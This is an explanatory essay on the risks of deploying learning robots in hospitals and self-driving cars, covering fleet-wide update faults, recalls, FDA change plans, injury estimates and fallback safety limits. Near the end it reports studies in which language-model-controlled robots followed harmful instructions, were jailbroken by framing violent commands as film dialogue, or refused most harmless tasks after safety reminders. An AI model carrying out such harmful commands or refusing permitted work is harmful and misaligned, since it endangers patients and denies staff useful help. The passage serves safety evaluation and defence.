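A large fleet also encounters rare faults more often. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA (2025) opened its investigation. At that pace, a fault that appears once in a million miles will appear about twice a week. If a manufacturer of delivery robots supplies 200 hospitals like the hypothetical one, its robots make 200,000 trips a day. An overnight update with a fault that appears once in 10,000 trips would cause about 20 failures the next day, and most hospitals would see none. Each hospital that did see one might take it for an isolated mishap. Only the manufacturer,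 or someone else who collects reports from all the hospitals, could recognise the pattern.

This is the main argument for updating one hospital before the rest. The fault would then occur about once every ten days at that hospital and not at all at the other 199. But the first hospital should not always be the same one, because its corridors may be unusually easy to navigate and its patients would bear the risk of every new release.

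Shared software also lets a company correct a whole fleet at once. An assistant chief of the Austin school district's police complained that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas about 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. The comparison is a little unfair, because a whole fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. But Waymo knew about the violations, since it paid each ticket on time, and it could change the behaviour of all its cars, while a ticketed driver can correct only their own.

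### A fault that no update can fix

In March 2026 Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci surgical robots, had to correct a hardware fault. Surgeons use a stapler on the robot to seal and cut blood vessels and other tissue. The staples come in disposable cartridges called reloads, which are colour-coded by tissue thickness. Some grey reloads for one 8 mm stapler did not form a complete line of staples, so the stapler could cut a blood vessel without sealing it. The surgeon might then have to switch to open surgery to stop the bleeding.

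Fierce Biotech's *Intuitive recalls surgical stapler reloads following patient death* reports that Intuitive had linked the fault to four serious injuries and one death by late February. On 11 March the company wrote to tell surgeons to stop using the grey reloads with that stapler and switch to alternatives. The FDA issued an early alert the following week.

The correction was to remove the stock from use. Waymo owns all its cars and could tell which software each one had, but Intuitive depended on hundreds of people in hospitals to read a letter, search storerooms and operating rooms, and remove the right boxes. A reload from a single missed box could injure the next patient. A hospital can check this correction by counting, though, whereas no count can establish that a software fix works. If the hospital bought 60 reloads, used 45 and removed 15, none are left.

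Withdrawing a product also carries less risk of creating new behaviour, but some risk remains. Surgeons have to switch to a reload or technique they may know less well, and a hospital that runs short may have to postpone operations. The withdrawal contains the hazard, but the manufacturer still has to find out why the staples failed before it can sell a corrected version.

### Updates that regulators approve in advance

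A manufacturer generally needs a new clearance from FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Learned software improves with more data, so this could mean a long series of applications. Since December 2022, US law has allowed FDA to authorise specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with its application for the device. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

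In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for modifying a device have three parts. The description of modifications lists the intended changes. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release the new version, and it specifies the results that version must achieve. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

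For example, the plan for a navigation system that outlines arteries on a scan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to be tested on 500 scans that the software has never processed, and to be at least as accurate as the old one for every group of patients, not just on average. If the new version is less accurate for children, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The plan wouldn't cover software that suggests where to cut, because that would be a different function.

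Such a plan speeds up expected improvements and commits the manufacturer to a pass mark before anyone knows the results. It helps much less with unexpected faults, because nobody can specify their repair in advance. The tests must also be broad enough to catch side effects. Waymo's August update changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and the damage appeared in a different feature. A protocol that tested only the accuracy of the artery outlines could likewise miss an effect on the instrument's displayed position, the kind of error that followed a software change to TruDi.

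For devices whose output is harder to specify, FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, open for comment until 19 October, describes several possible ways to monitor devices after sale, in proportion to their risk. The paper also discusses foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies build into their products. If a robot manufacturer relies on one, the supplier may update the model while the manufacturer's own code stays the same. The manufacturer would then need to rerun its regression tests before the new model reached any hospital, which it can do only if its contract lets it keep using the old model in the meantime.

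## When is learning from deployment acceptable if harm cannot be undone?

If a robot's failure kills a patient or causes a stroke, fixing the robot can protect only later patients. So before a hospital relies on learning from use, it should estimate how many people a hidden fault would injure before anyone corrected it.

### The harm that comes before the fix

If a fault is present from the first day and use stays constant, the estimate is

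expected injuries = uses per day × days until the fix × probability of injury per use

Suppose the hypothetical hospital's delivery robots have a fault that injures someone once in 100,000 trips on average, and it takes 60 days to find and fix. At 1,000 trips a day, the expected toll is 1,000 × 60 × 1/100,000 = 0.6 injuries. That means about a 45% chance of at least one injury. The toll changes in proportion to the size of the fleet and the delay:

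| Situation | Trips per day | Days until the fix | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 1,000 | 60 | 0.6 |
| One hospital, quick detection | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| One hospital, slow detection | 1,000 | 365 | 3.7 |
| 200 hospitals | 200,000 | 60 | 120 |
| 200 hospitals, quick detection | 200,000 | 10 | 20 |

A fix within 60 days would usually depend on near misses or other early signs, because the first injury at one hospital would occur after 100 days on average. If injuries are the only sign, at least one person gets hurt no matter how quickly the fault is repaired.

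A fault shows up sooner in a large fleet, but more people are hurt while it is being fixed. Suppose each hospital averages one injury every 100 days, and the manufacturer recognises the pattern after three injuries and then needs three weeks to change the software. With robots in one hospital, the third injury would come after about 300 days, and about 0.2 more injuries would be expected during the repair. With robots in 200 hospitals, it would come after about a day and a half, and about 42 more would be expected. Pausing the robots for those three weeks would prevent these further injuries.

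Hospitals should estimate irreversible harm separately from other harm. If one in 50 delivery-robot injuries were permanent, one hospital could expect 0.012 permanent injuries in 60 days. A bone-milling robot that does three operations a day, with a fault that permanently damages a nerve in one operation in 1,000, would cause an expected 0.18 in the same period. That is 15 times as many, although the delivery robots make more than 300 trips for each milling operation. If the nerve damage took two years to show, about 2,200 patients would have had the operation by then, and about two of them would have damage that switching off the robot could not undo.

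Nobody knows the probability of injury before deployment. After 500 trips without an injury, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 167 trips, and at that rate the full fleet would injure about 360 people in 60 days. But the hospital controls how many trips the robots make and how closely staff watch them, so it can limit the number of injuries without knowing the probability.

### RAND's case against waiting

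Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. Nidhi Kalra, co-author of the mileage calculation described earlier, and David Groves made this case for self-driving cars in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a report from the American research organisation RAND. Crashes killed more than 37,000 people in the United States in 2016, and the report attributes more than 90% of crashes to human error. Self-driving software improves as it encounters more roads and weather, but small test fleets gather that experience slowly. On this view, if cars must be nearly perfect before they go on sale, people will keep dying in crashes that the cars would have avoided, and the cars will take longer to improve.

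Kalra and Groves modelled 500 possible futures. RAND's article compares two of them:

| | Early sale | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-sale future, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early sale saved more lives than waiting in the short term in most of the 500 futures, and waiting did not save more lives in the long term in any of them.

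Kalra compared self-driving cars to new human drivers, whom society lets onto the road with modest skills because they need practice, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. An earlier RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), suggested that even cars slightly less safe than human drivers might save lives overall if early use improved them quickly.

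Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, when the 2017 analysis came out. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

### What the case assumes about improvement

In RAND's scenario where self-driving cars are sold early, eight-ninths of the eventual yearly benefit comes from improvement after launch. If the cars drive 80% of all miles, they cut deaths by about 8% when they are 10% safer than human drivers and by about 72% when they are 90% safer. More miles make improvement likely but don't guarantee it. For example, a software update introduced Waymo's school bus fault.

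It is also hard to verify how safe a system is when deployment begins. Koopman and Widen point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that robotaxi companies were then claiming only one to three million miles each, far too few to compare their death rates with those of human drivers. RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to measure whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

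Koopman and Widen add that an overloaded phone network or a power cut affecting traffic signals could disrupt hundreds of cars at once, just as a bad update could. A forecast that treats crashes as independent would miss such a cluster.

The actual rollout fell somewhere between RAND's two scenarios. Consumers could not buy driverless cars in 2020. Waymo instead expanded its own fleet, and its cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That supports RAND's view that cars can be useful before they are perfect. But it also suggests that a company can make its cars much more than 10% safer than human drivers before most of the public encounters them.

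### Who bears the risk

Total deaths can fall while the risk rises for some people. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) presents Lin's argument that a fall in road deaths may still be unethical if, for instance, more cyclists die. Koopman and Widen quote a similar example from Goodall, in which self-driving cars kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines an extreme case in which driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He thinks the public would reasonably reject this. In his view, driverless cars should meet several minimum standards, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and doing well on one shouldn't excuse doing badly on another.

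If regulators stopped deployment in Koopman's example and went back to human drivers, 30,000 more people would die each year. They could instead respond to such a clear pattern with a remedy, such as keeping the cars away from schools, that might save the children without losing the other lives. The example is therefore a good argument for looking at who gets hurt, but a weaker one for stopping deployment altogether.

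Early deployment also moves risk from future road users to present ones. *When human beings are like drunk robots* argues that driverless cars should not be sold until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars are safer for other road users.

RAND's argument applies to some hospital robots much better than others. Suppose delivery robots prevent 20 back strains a year among porters but break two patients' hips. Total injuries fall, but the patients bear a serious risk mainly for the porters' benefit. Now suppose a robot treats strokes in hospitals that have no specialist. Of every 100 patients, it saves ten who would otherwise have died and kills two who would otherwise have lived. Waiting to use it would mean eight more deaths per 100 patients, and the people at risk are the ones who stand to gain. The case for early use is far stronger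 for the stroke robot, even though its errors are much more dangerous.

### What happens if trust collapses

Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash, even of a fairly safe car, could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life in the long run. Groves told Transport Topics that the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought the right time to start deployment was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

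RAND's waiting scenario also involves a twenty-year delay. If self-driving cars went on sale in 2020, were halted almost immediately and returned nearly perfect in 2040, the result would be about as bad as waiting. It would be worse if the halt also stopped development, or if frightened buyers stayed away after the cars returned.

So far, a loss of trust in one company has not stopped the others. Koopman (2024) notes that California asked Cruise to halve its active fleet in August 2023 after an injury crash with a fire truck. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits two months later, after the pedestrian collision, yet Waymo kept expanding. But public hostility remains a problem. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions attempts to burn test vehicles in Texas.

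People may also demand more than a small improvement. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance might require cars 100 times as safe. Waymo's injury crash rate is between a sixth and a fifth of its human benchmark, so if injury crashes are a fair measure, it would meet only the lower standard.

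Hospital staff can lose trust in robots without anyone being hurt. The Danish porters who poured food into robots were reacting to blocked hallways and extra work.

### Consent in the ward and the corridor

A patient in a surgical trial can agree to a risk, but that agreement means little unless someone explains that the robot or its software is new, which harms might be permanent, how often the surgeon has used it, and what the usual treatment is. A patient having a stroke may be unable to understand this, so a relative may have to decide.

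Visitors in a hospital corridor usually can't choose whether to be near a robot. They can learn about the robots from a sign at the entrance, but they can't avoid them if that corridor is the only way to the ward. Some patients can't understand the sign, and staff may worry that refusing to work near a robot will count against them.

*20 Recommendations*, a European ethical guidance document on self-driving cars, says that experiments with the technology should not put road users' lives in danger. Read literally, this would rule out almost every road test, since none is free of risk. A more workable rule is that a test shouldn't make the road more dangerous than it would otherwise be. The equivalent in a hospital would be that robots shouldn't put people in the corridor at greater risk than porters with trolleys do.

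The hospital can also offer another route, run early trials at night, and give patients' representatives a say in when the trial must stop. These measures reduce the risk people face without agreeing to it, but they don't amount to consent. Promising compensation is also fair, although it can't undo a death.

### Looking for failures without hurting anyone

Engineers can learn from simulation without hurting anyone, but what they learn applies to the real robot only if the simulation matches its hardware. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a report on an engineering panel, gives the example of software trained on high-definition simulated video that fails because the real camera has a much lower resolution.

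Engineers can also search for failures by giving the software difficult or harmful requests. This matters for robots that use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn spoken instructions into plans. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 such models, released between January 2024 and April 2026.

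Each model received a description of a simulated patient room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. It could choose from 11 robot skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. The researchers then gave it 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, one at a time. These included ignoring an emergency alarm and pushing a patient out of bed. The model could refuse or send commands to a mock server, which replied as if a robot had carried them out.

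Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged the responses against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The violation rate is the share of responses in which GPT-5.4 found at least one violation.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average violation rate | 54.4% |
| Lowest and highest rates | 6.3% and 98.1% |
| Median for 26 proprietary models | 23.7% |
| Median for 46 open-weight models | 72.8% |
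| Average refusal rate for harmless instructions | 11.9% |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse on average, though hospitals may prefer them because patients' data can stay in the building. Newer models tended to do better. Extra medical training made no clear difference, since seven of 14 medically trained models had lower violation rates than the general models they were compared with.

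Reminding models to behave responsibly also achieved little. When Nakao and Takemoto added such reminders to the prompts of the 17 models with the highest rates, the average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, one small medical model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7%, which would make a robot useless.

The models more often obeyed instructions to delay an emergency response or adjust a device than instructions to steal or smash things. But some of the device instructions are ambiguous. One is to raise the oxygen supply on a life support machine, which could be a sensible order from a doctor. The test therefore partly measures whether a model questions the speaker's authority, although the model has no information about who is speaking. The judging also has weaknesses, since Nakao and Takemoto checked only 45 responses by hand and GPT-5.4 was both the judge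 and one of the models tested.

Testing a model without a physical robot can show that it will plan harmful actions, and it allows models to be compared cheaply before they are used with patients. It can't measure how often a robot would hurt someone, because that also depends on how often people give harmful instructions, whether the robot can carry them out, and whether another safeguard intervenes. Suppose one instruction in 10,000 is harmful, the model follows half of those, and other safeguards block nine in ten of the resulting actions. The robot would carry out a harmful action once in 200,000 instructions. The test also leaves out accidents during harmless tasks, such as spilling a hot drink on a patient.

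The test also did not include attempts to trick the models. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, describes such attempts in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026). He and his colleagues found that robots refused openly violent commands but accepted dangerous ones presented as dialogue for a film. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for a bomb.

Lindahl (2025) summarises a study by Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues in which every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. The researchers concluded that language models should not be the only systems controlling a robot.

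### Limits that the learned software can't override

Barez recommends safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. For a speed limit to be independent of the learned software, it needs its own sensor and a simple controller that can cut power to the motors regardless of what the software commands.

Speed limits are effective because a moving robot's energy rises with the square of its speed. A 100 kg delivery robot has 200 joules of energy at two metres a second but only 50 at one metre a second. It also stops in a shorter distance at the lower speed. If it takes a quarter of a second to react and then brakes at two metres per second squared, it needs 0.5 metres to stop instead of 1.5. Halving the speed therefore makes a collision less likely and any injury probably less severe, even if the software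 still mistakes patients for furniture.

Low speed also has drawbacks. It delays urgent medicine, and Li and colleagues note that a vehicle in a parking area may briefly need to exceed a low speed limit to avoid becoming an obstruction.

A force limit suits a robot that hands over cups better than one that cuts bone, because cutting bone takes enough force to damage a nerve. A surgical team can instead mark the nerve on the patient's scan as an exclusion zone, where the cutter must not go. But if the scan is 2 mm out of line with the patient's body, so is the zone. This exclusion zone is independent of the learned software but still depends on the scan and the tracking.

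In a corridor, a laser scanner can stop a robot near any object without identifying it, so a draped bed and a person get the same protection. But a scanner at ankle height may miss a tray or an arm that sticks out from a bed. Hospitals can also ban robots from whole areas, such as a ward for premature babies, which prevents collisions there but provides no experience of how robots work in those areas.

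None of these limits covers harm that depends on context. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water, where the movement is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A robot can also deliver the wrong drug slowly, gently and without entering a forbidden zone.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a robot during an operation may not make the patient safe. If a robot arm loses power while holding a blood vessel closed, the vessel could bleed if the arm goes limp, and the surgeon might not be able to reach it if the arm freezes. A bone-milling robot should usually stop its cutter at once, but that leaves the patient under anaesthetic with a half-finished joint. The surgical team needs a way to remove the robot, as well as the tools and skills to finish by hand.

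Delivery robots can create a similar danger in an evacuation. In a corridor 2.4 metres wide, a stopped robot 70 cm wide leaves enough room for one bed, but not for two to pass each other. A fire could also cut power to the Wi-Fi, and if the robots need the network to move, all 20 would stop at once. If each robot spends a fifth of its working time on evacuation routes, about four would probably stop on those routes, and the chance that none would is only about 1%.

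To avoid this, each robot could store a map of safe parking places and drive to one without the network. Staff also need a way to move a robot that has lost power. Brakes that lock when the power fails keep a robot from rolling down a ramp, but they can leave a heavy one stuck in a doorway, so it needs a release handle that any nurse can find and use.

A self-driving car can cause harm by stopping at the wrong moment. Koopman and Widen describe an example, based on a real crash, in which a robotaxi turned across oncoming traffic because its software predicted that an approaching car would turn off the road. The prediction was wrong, the robotaxi stopped in the other car's path, and the collision injured several people. Koopman and Widen recommend that companies assess what could happen after a stop, including further collisions and blocked emergency services.

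Moving out of the way isn't always safer. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. A fallback that involves movement needs sensors that can detect a person under or against the machine and that keep working after a crash. Hospitals can test their fallbacks during a fire drill by cutting the network, leaving empty robots wherever they stop, and timing how long staff take to clear the way for a bed.
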